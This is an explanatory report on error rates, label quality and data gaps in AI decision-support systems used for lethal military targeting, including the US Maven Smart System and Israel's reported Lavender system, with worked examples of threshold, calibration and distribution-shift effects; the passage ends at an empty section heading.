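# Error rates and data limits in AI decision support for lethal targeting

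## How AI systems help choose military targets

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Much of this work is sorting information, and militaries have long used software to help with it. A decision support system is software that gives information or recommendations to the person who formally makes a decision. Older systems follow fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. Newer ones learn from data. They pick out vehicles in drone video, score people by their phone records, or search many databases at once and rank the results. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review reported uses by the United States in Iraq and Syria, by Israel in Gaza and by Ukraine against Russia.

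The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. Such software shapes much of what decision-makers see before they make the final decision. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A 2026 study of such software by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with that statement.

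### From sensor data to strike

Military doctrines divide the targeting process differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and repeat. In a hypothetical case, a drone passes over an industrial estate where a truck-mounted missile launcher stands beside a warehouse.

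Detection comes first. A computer-vision model, a program that finds objects in images, scans the video and marks the truck. On a Maven user's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Without the model, an analyst would have to be watching that feed at that moment to spot the truck. The US had far more cameras than trained analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some round-the-clock drone footage went entirely unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

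An analyst then has to establish whether the object is really a launcher and whose it is. The analyst confirms or rejects the software's label and looks for other evidence, such as a radar signal from the same spot or an intercepted call. The platform helps by putting these sources on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

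If the evidence holds up, the launcher goes on a target list and is ranked against other entries. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can use a language model inside Maven to generate lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank the entries by strategic importance. Language models are systems trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write summaries in ordinary prose.

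Verifying a target is a separate step from identifying it. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to confirm that it may lawfully attack the target, so someone has to compare the launcher and its surroundings with reference data such as maps, site records and lists of protected places. Software speeds up the comparison, but the result can still be wrong if the records are out of date. Staff also estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. There is little public evidence that AI helps with this step. Blanchard and Bruun mention only that some commentators have suggested it does, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and so do not get them.

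The platform routes the request up the chain of command for approval. It proposes aircraft or other weapons and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After approval, the user can send the order from the same screen and watch the strike on a drone feed. Klare adds that the system can then review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, restarting the process.

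The officer who approves the strike on the launcher therefore sees the result of many earlier steps. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Most chances to introduce or catch a wrong label come before a commander looks at anything.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team" and put Cukor in charge of it. The immediate problem was drone video from the Middle East, which came to more than 4 million hours by 2019. Thousands of people labelled and catalogued the images. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's history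 of the project, dates Maven's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, eight months after the project began.

The name "Maven" now refers to both a programme and a platform. The programme includes a set of detection models, which the Pentagon calls automated target recognition. The platform, the Maven Smart System, takes in those detections along with much other data, including drone video, satellite and radar images, signals intelligence and documents. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Its language-model functions first ran on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it has since recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

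Responsibility for Maven has moved between offices. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over oversight of the platform and directed that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. The office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme when asked in November for *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), so outsiders cannot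 currently tell who is accountable for how well it works.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

The war with Iran accounts for much of that growth. It began on 28 February 2026, and in the first 24 hours US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds and ten times what CSIS believes was possible before the system existed. The public count doesn't show how many of those targets planners had prepared before the war. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus,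 gives a figure of 13,500 strikes and states that Maven supported almost all of them, but for both claims it cites a Reuters story from 20 March, three weeks into the war. The White House count is more reliable, and Maven's share of the strikes remains uncertain.

Another frequently cited figure is that 20 people using Maven did work that took 2,000 people in 2003. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets. In these exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The comparison concerns efficiency and does not measure how often either cell misidentified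 its targets. CSIS goes further and claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is the same comparison of staff numbers.

Probasco also reports that the army aims to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How a model learns to mark a target

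Most models in these systems learn from examples. To create training data for a detector, people collect images and label each object in them, for example as a "launcher" or "lorry". During training, a computer runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this many times. The model learns to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones, because it gets the ground truth (what each object really is) only through the people who labelled the images.

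A large number of training images can sound more impressive than it is, because the count doesn't show which weather, angles or kinds of vehicle the images contain. Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean manufacturer, advertises an anti-tank missile whose target-recognition software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that this many frames would last less than ten hours at normal film speed. The comparison is a little unfair, since neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, while a developer can choose stills for their variety.

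Developers keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training. They run the finished model on the test set and count its mistakes to estimate how well it will do on new images. This estimate holds only if the new images resemble those in the test set.

A detector usually gives each object a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the system marks an object as a target. If the system is looking for launchers, a farm lorry that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a launcher that scores below it is a false negative. With a threshold of 0.9, the system will mark fewer lorries but miss more launchers than with a threshold of 0.5. Unless the scores separate launchers from lorries perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore weighing the risk to people near the lorry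 against the risk to people within the launcher's range.

### Detectors, scores and platforms

*Stop Saying "AI"* argues that critics lump together systems that fail in different ways. For targeting, three kinds of output need separate treatment, because evidence that one is accurate is only weak evidence that the others are.

A detector finds objects in images. Its mistakes are about appearance, such as taking a lorry for a launcher, and a person who looks at the same image can often catch them. But the image may not show who is in a vehicle or why it is there. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software flagged a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two of the three men inside. The third, who lost an arm, said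 they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about it.

Some AI systems score people by how closely they resemble known or suspected fighters. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly searched metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network (who called whom, from where, and when) for patterns of travel and contact typical of couriers for terrorist groups. It gave everyone in the data a score, and a high score meant a suspected courier. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that Skynet was probably only one part of how the US identified targets. Israel's later Lavender system reportedly gives people in Gaza a risk score.

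A reviewer can see a launcher in an image but cannot see whether a person is a courier. A score measures how closely someone resembles people already labeled as couriers, and a taxi driver or an aid worker may well have similar travel and phone patterns. Checking the score requires separate evidence about the person, which may not exist or may take days to gather.

A platform such as the Maven Smart System joins records from many sources, then summarises and ranks them. Even when every component works as designed, the result can be wrong because the platform has attached an outdated record to the right coordinates. US maps apparently had this error for the school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the war. Language models can also drop the word "possibly" from a summary, or add a statement that none of the source documents supports. The platform also takes in errors from the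 detectors and scores that feed it, and a doubtful detection may look much more certain as one line in a ranked list. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not involve AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The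 safety of decision support therefore depends heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

In practice, the line between supporting an operator's decision and engaging a target autonomously can depend on a setting. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. In auto-fire mode, the system launches at a false positive that an operator might have caught in manual mode. Some Ukrainian drones blur the line differently, with "last mile" software that lets them continue to a target without their operator if jamming cuts the radio link.

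Weak human review also blurs the line between supporting a decision and making one. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement, and they describe a concern that reviewers will approve recommendations without scrutiny. Someone who quickly approves a long list without access to the underlying data formally makes every decision but may contribute very little to any of them. Feldstein considers the time US operators have to review targets "exceedingly small", though he gives no figure.

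Regulation has so far relied on the formal distinction between autonomous weapons and software that advises a person. The Pentagon's best-known directive on the subject, 3000.09, concerns autonomy in weapon systems. A 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development and recommendations to engage. That would cover systems like Maven, even though a person gives the order.

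## Labels: what the system is taught to call a target

A label is the answer attached to a training or test example, such as "tank" or "fighter". It may differ from the ground truth, which is what the person or object really is. Developers normally use labels to test a model as well as to train it, so if the training and test data contain the same labeling error, a model that has learned the error will be scored as correct.

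The gap between label and ground truth depends on what the label describes. In the earlier example of a launcher on an industrial estate, a clear image is enough to label the vehicle "truck". The label "missile launcher" requires a better image and someone who knows what a launcher looks like under a tarpaulin. "Enemy launcher" requires evidence about who controls it. Labelling the driver "fighter" requires inferring his legal status from what he has done and for whom, which no image of him in the cab will show.

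### Labelling images at scale

Maven's detection models learned from millions of military images that annotators had labelled by hand. An annotator typically draws a box around each object and picks a class from a fixed list. Written instructions cover awkward cases, such as whether a burnt-out tank still counts as a "tank". The model learns whatever convention the annotators follow, so if they label wrecks as tanks, the detector will mark wrecks as tanks too.

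Good labels for military images are expensive. Companies that build commercial vision software can hire almost anyone to label cats or traffic lights, but military images are often classified, so annotators need security clearances. Many of the objects are also hard to tell apart, especially in radar or infrared images, so labelling them takes trained analysts, whom armed forces also need for current intelligence work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a labelling contract called Sequoia worth up to $708 million. Analysts still can't be certain what an ambiguous image shows, however much is spent on labelling.

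Experts disagree about such images, and the usual measure of agreement, the share of items given the same label, can understate how much. Suppose two annotators sort the same 1,000 vehicles into launchers and lorries, and each labels 100 of them as launchers. They give the same label to 900 vehicles, an agreement rate of 90%. Since both used "launcher" equally often, the 100 disagreements must consist of 50 vehicles that only the first annotator called launchers and 50 that only the second did. They therefore agree on only 50 launchers, half of what each of them found. Most of the 900 matches are the 850 vehicles that both called lorries, and most of those were probably easy to label.

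When analysts disagree about how to label an image, developers often take a majority vote or ask a senior analyst to decide. The training data then records only one label, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a five-to-zero vote. Developers can instead record the split as part of the label so that the model learns which images are doubtful, but they then have to pay several experts with security clearances to review every image.

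Even unanimous annotators can be wrong, for example if they all mistake an inflatable decoy for a launcher. For objects, a developer can get labels that are certain to be correct by parking a real launcher and a decoy on a test range and photographing both from the air, but there is no equivalent way to label people as fighters.

### Who counts as a fighter

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, allows an attacker to aim at civilians only while they are directly taking part in the fighting (Saito and Godsoe, *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation, all of which must hold. The act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be meant to help one side of the conflict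 against the other.

An annotator who applied this test would need a record of what someone did, a judgement about its purpose, and a date. A farmer who fires a mortar loses his protection from attack while he does so and regains it afterwards, unless he has joined an armed group. Unlike the label "truck", the label "fighter" can stop being true, and it will stay in the data after that unless the developer gives it an expiry date.

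Members of an organised armed group, such as the military wing of Hamas, are lawful targets for longer than that, but membership is also hard to define. Under the Red Cross guidance, only people whose continuing role is to take part in the fighting count as members, which leaves out a group's cooks and clerks. Some armed forces, including those of the United States, take a wider view. Two careful annotators with the same complete file on a man could therefore label him differently.

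Analysts rarely have a complete file, so they work from indirect signs, such as a name on a captured payroll, an intercepted call, or a phone that was often near other suspects' phones. A payroll entry is fairly strong evidence of employment, but an armed movement that also governs employs teachers and police officers. Shared phone contacts are much weaker evidence. Once an analyst has turned either into the label "fighter", the label doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

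### What officers reported about Lavender

The most detailed public account of such labels in use is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *‘Lavender’* describes an Israeli system of the same name for marking suspected militants in Gaza. It relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The army rejects their central claims.

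According to the officers, the army needed Lavender because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to "incriminate" each one by checking the evidence of his seniority, his address and the times he was home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said B., a senior officer, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

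Lavender reportedly drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, identifying features (measurable characteristics) that they shared, and then searched for those features in everyone else. Officers did not supply a list. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features for a "target machine" of this type: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. People who have fled bombing may well change phones and move often too.

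Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, have analysed the published evidence. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developer labels a few confirmed militants as "positives" and leaves everyone else unlabelled, including civilians and any militants intelligence has not found. The model can then estimate how closely each person's data resemble those of the known militants.

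To turn that resemblance into a probability, the developer also needs the share of all militants whom intelligence services have already identified, and usually has to guess it. Suppose that 10 percent of the people with a certain profile are known militants. If the services have identified one militant in five, about half of the people with this profile are militants, because 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. If they have identified one in two, the figure is 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that the known militants are a fair sample of all militants. B.'s remark suggests that they were not, since most of the people Lavender marked were junior and the army had known little about junior members. No public information shows whether or how the developers corrected for this, so a Lavender score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a militant.

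Officers then chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. On days when they ran short of targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted for more. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of the population. B. added that the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He seems to have been describing two changes: a lower threshold, which adds people who resemble the known militants less, and a broader definition, which changes who counts as a known militant. When the army used a broader definition, he said, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers, who carry out rescues and fight fires.

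Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included in the training data civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. He also objected to the effect on other civilians. The employees' phones show the calls and movements of civilians, so a model trained on them will give higher scores to other civilians who live in a similar way. The number of such employees in the training data is not public.

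About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged the system right about 90 percent of the time, and the army then gave general approval to use its lists. The widely repeated 10 percent error rate comes from this check. It refers to the people marked, not to everyone in Gaza, and the sample size leaves some uncertainty.

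The larger problem is that the standard the checkers used is unclear. Abraham describes the 90 percent in one place as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but infers in another that the remaining 10 percent did not belong to the military wing at all. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll would meet the first standard but could fail the second. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training team, they would have counted every civil defence worker Lavender marked as a correct identification. The 10 percent is therefore the rate at which the checkers disagreed with Lavender. The true error rate could be higher, or it could be lower if the checkers wrongly cleared some militants. It also doesn't follow that 3,700 of the 37,000 were innocent, because the army may have drawn the sample under a different threshold.

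The officers said that after the approval they no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had marked someone. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the person was a man, on the assumption that the military wings have no women. This check can catch a woman marked in error but not a civilian man. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice, and checked dozens a day.

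A wrong label put more than one life at risk, because other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Two sources said that for each junior militant the army at first permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army would then bomb at home with his family.

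### The army's denial

In its reply, published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

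According to a longer explanation from the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under this procedure, a person's presence in Lavender can never be the sole basis for targeting him. The army maintains that the tool makes errors less likely.

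Much of the army's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the army mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A rule that analysts must verify each target does not show that they had time to do so, or that their superiors wanted them to. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant and whether the army approved the system's lists wholesale.

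There is evidence of prediction besides the six officers' accounts. +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He was describing an operation in May 2021, did not name Lavender, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Still, the lecture shows that the army had this type of software two years before the war, which makes the officers' description more credible than the comparison with a spreadsheet.

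The public evidence on wholesale approval is testimony. B. defended the statistical approach and said that he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His belief in the method makes his admission of 20-second checks somewhat more credible. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary that draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The larger number of witnesses helps, but the film is weak as independent confirmation because it shares a journalist with the original report, also conceals its witnesses' identities, and includes testimony that +972 had already published. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them, which it has not done.

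The problem of labels remains in the army's own account, which describes Lavender as organising intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". The category an analyst assigns to a person is a label, whether a model learns from it or a colleague looks it up in a database. If the analyst defined "operative" too broadly, the database will contain the same mistake.

### Random and systematic label errors

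How much a wrong label matters depends on whether the errors are scattered or follow a pattern. Take a test with 1,000 people, each labelled either "fighter" or "not a fighter", and suppose that one label in ten is wrong at random, through slips of the hand or mistaken names. The model under test is really right about 95 percent of people, so it gets 950 right and 50 wrong. Of the 950, only 855 have correct labels, and the test counts the other 95 as the model's mistakes. Of the 50 it gets wrong, five happen to have wrong labels that match its answer, and the test counts those as correct. The measured accuracy is

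0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

or 86 percent. The test makes the model look nearly three times as error-prone as it is. Even a perfect model would score only 90 percent.

A developer can correct for this by having experts carefully recheck a few hundred of the labels. If a share *e* of them is wrong, the true accuracy is (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which here gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. The formula holds only if the label errors are independent of the model's errors. Random errors in the training data don't push the model in a consistent direction, so with enough examples it can usually still learn the real pattern, although a large model may memorise some of the wrong labels.

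Systematic errors are different because the test contains the same mistake as the training data. Suppose that 1,000 people in the test are labelled "fighter", but 100 of them are civil defence workers whom the developers included because they defined "fighter" too broadly. A model that has learned this definition perfectly marks those 1,000 people and no one else. It scores 100 percent, yet it is wrong about a tenth of the people it marked. No calculation on the test results will reveal this error.

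The usual remedies fail too. More data from the same source adds more civil defence workers with the same label. A second annotator who follows the same instructions will agree with the first. Rechecking labels helps only if the reviewer questions the definition. The share of errors need not stay at a tenth once the model is in use, since it will also mark other people whose lives resemble those of rescue workers. An article from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of armed conflict, makes the general point that overly broad or ambiguous categories lead to systematically flawed output.

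Lavender's reported mistakes include both scattered and systematic errors. Some of the people it wrongly flagged reportedly had the same name and nickname as a militant. These errors are fairly scattered, and an analyst who opens the file has a good chance of noticing them. The civil defence workers are the clearest case of systematic error. A manual check that used the training team's definition would have caught the namesakes but passed the civil defence workers, so the reported 10 percent error rate may consist mostly of errors that are easier to find.

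### Ground truth after a strike

In principle, investigators could establish the missing ground truth after a strike by examining what it hit. This often works for objects, since a destroyed launcher looks different from a destroyed lorry, but it often fails for people. A body under a collapsed house seldom carries proof of membership in an armed group, and relatives and armies have reasons to describe the dead differently. The dispute over whether three men in the Syrian village of Barisha were a threat or farm labourers driving home began in 2019 and continues.

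The same difficulty affects casualty figures for whole wars. In a later investigation with the Guardian, Abraham reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants killed in Gaza as of May 2025, and concluded that at least 83 percent of the Palestinians killed were civilians. That is nearly five civilians for each militant, whereas Israeli officials had generally claimed one or two. The calculation counts all the other dead as civilians, so 83 percent would be too high if the army failed to identify some of the fighters it killed, and too low if it wrongly entered civilians as militants. If the entries draw on the same intelligence that put people on target lists, a man wrongly labeled a militant before a strike will probably still be labeled one afterwards.

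Better records would help. But according to a report described by The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon has cut staff at its main centre for preventing civilian casualties and scrapped a database of civilian harm records, while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

In February 2024, a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a condolence letter. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. But when The Independent and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked about the case, the military said it could not tell whether any particular strike had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used it, developers cannot determine whether a wrong label led to his death.

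## Gaps in collected data and failure in new conditions

Accurate labels help only with things that have been photographed or recorded. Armed forces have enormous archives of some scenes and almost no data on others. A detector trained on these archives can fail on a snow-covered tank or an ambulance even if every label is correct.

### What armed forces collect

Maven's first training data came largely from the Middle East because US drones were flying there. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that the team also had several years of older footage, stored in cupboards, but could not use it because it did not work with current systems. The team had to persuade different groups to let it collect new footage, for example from helicopters.

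When the team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The navy handed over data after some resistance, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, buoys, infrared systems and other sources.

Images of enemy equipment are harder to collect. Nobody can photograph Russian or Chinese anti-aircraft missiles from every side and in any weather, as a driverless car company can photograph pedestrians and streetlights. Armed forces may have plenty of satellite or drone images taken from above but very few from other angles, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the news site Defense One. Peacetime surveillance fills part of the gap, and in 2023 the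 US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. But a navy at war may paint, light and group its ships differently.

Secrecy also keeps existing images from developers who need them. A picture of a missile battery can reveal where the camera was and how much detail it can capture, so the agency that owns the picture may refuse to share it with allies or even with other parts of its own government.

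Data about people have further gaps. CSET points out that observers usually see human behaviour only indirectly and that behaviour varies between populations. Night-time journeys that are unusual in one district may be normal in another where people work shifts.

Drone crews mostly film places where they expect to find an enemy. Their footage includes many civilians, but mainly as background, and annotators told to mark tanks have no reason to label a civilian van.

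### Protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings protected under the Geneva Conventions. Intentionally attacking people or objects that carry these emblems is a war crime. The law also protects relief workers, but the UN markings and aid agency logos that identify them come in far more designs.

A detector could learn to recognise all of them, but Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* says they "appear to be absent from training sets or treated as background noise". This is a judgement rather than a count, since armed forces rarely publish their training data. Public descriptions of the data are consistent with it but don't prove it. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones among the objects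 in Ukraine's archive of battlefield images. It doesn't mention ambulances, but the list gives only examples.

The article's claims about testing are better supported. It reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. A developer may still include ambulances in the training data, but nobody has to check whether the algorithm learns to recognise them.

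A detector with no "ambulance" class may treat an ambulance as background. It then won't mark the ambulance as a target, but it also won't warn the user that one is parked beside a launcher. If the detector has learned to recognise military lorries and the ambulance looks enough like one, it may mark the ambulance as a military lorry. Many classifiers make this mistake more likely because they divide a total score of 1 among the classes they have, so an ambulance can get a high score for one class even if every class is wrong.

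Aid workers can resemble armed forces in other data too. They travel in convoys (sometimes in armoured vehicles), store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. A system that looks for these patterns needs examples of aid convoys to learn the difference.

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored* also cites the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. The paper raises "a very real possibility" that an algorithm matched the scene to a pattern for car bombs. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, states that Maven played no part in that strike. The strike is therefore weak evidence about training data, but it shows how closely an innocent scene can resemble a threat.

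The article proposes pass/fail tests in which a system must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders confirm, before they use a system, that testers have checked it against the aid organisations working in the area. This gap is one of the easiest in military data to fill, because ambulances are common, their markings are public, and photographing them requires no spying.

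Recognising emblems would solve only part of the problem. In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, a red cross one metre wide is about three pixels across. Radar does not register colour, and a painted cross may barely show in an infrared image, which records heat. An ambulance may have no visible emblem, so the lack of one must never count as evidence that a vehicle is a target. Fighters can also misuse the emblem, which the law prohibits. The authors accept this risk, arguing that an enemy's crime does not cancel the duty to protect civilians.

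### How a gap becomes an error

Training adjusts a model to fit its examples. Suppose nearly every launcher in those examples stands on sand and nearly every lorry on asphalt. The model can then reduce its errors by treating sand as evidence of a launcher. Nothing in the training data penalises this shortcut, but it fails in a green field.

The test set should catch the problem, but it usually comes from the same archive. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 images, 900 show clear weather and 100 show snow. The model is right about 94 percent of the images in clear weather and 54 percent of those in snow. Its overall accuracy is

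0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.90

or 90 percent. An army then uses the model in a northern winter, where the proportions are reversed:

0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.54 = 0.58

The model is the same, but its accuracy has dropped to 58 percent because the mix of images has changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use.

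A developer who had reported the results for snow separately could have predicted the drop. If the test set had contained no snow, the developer would have had no 54 percent figure to include in the calculation, and the test result would have been a reassuring 94 percent. Similarly, a test set without ambulances can't reveal mistakes about ambulances, however large the test set is.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

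A drop in accuracy would do less harm if the model's confidence dropped too, because reviewers could see which detections to doubt. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections made with 0.9 confidence are correct.

To measure calibration, developers often sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of each group:

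ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Suppose the model in the earlier example gives every answer with a confidence of 0.9. Its calibration error is 0 on the test set, where it is right 90 percent of the time, and 0.32 in the northern winter. A developer who measures good calibration in one set of conditions therefore can't assume it in another.

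The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The program performed well at first, when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the new data, although its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data and considered the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

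These are one officer's round numbers, and Simpson did not give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change reduced accuracy. Military Times later described the 25 percent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The result is also five years old and does not indicate how accurate current models are.

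A model's confidence scores come from the same training as its answers and can have the same gaps. Developers can recalibrate a model by adjusting its scores to fit a new set of labelled examples, but the examples must come from the new conditions. Although recalibration alone would not have made the Air Force program more accurate, it would have lowered the program's scores to around 0.25, which would at least have given a reviewer reason not to rely on it.

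### Maven outside the desert

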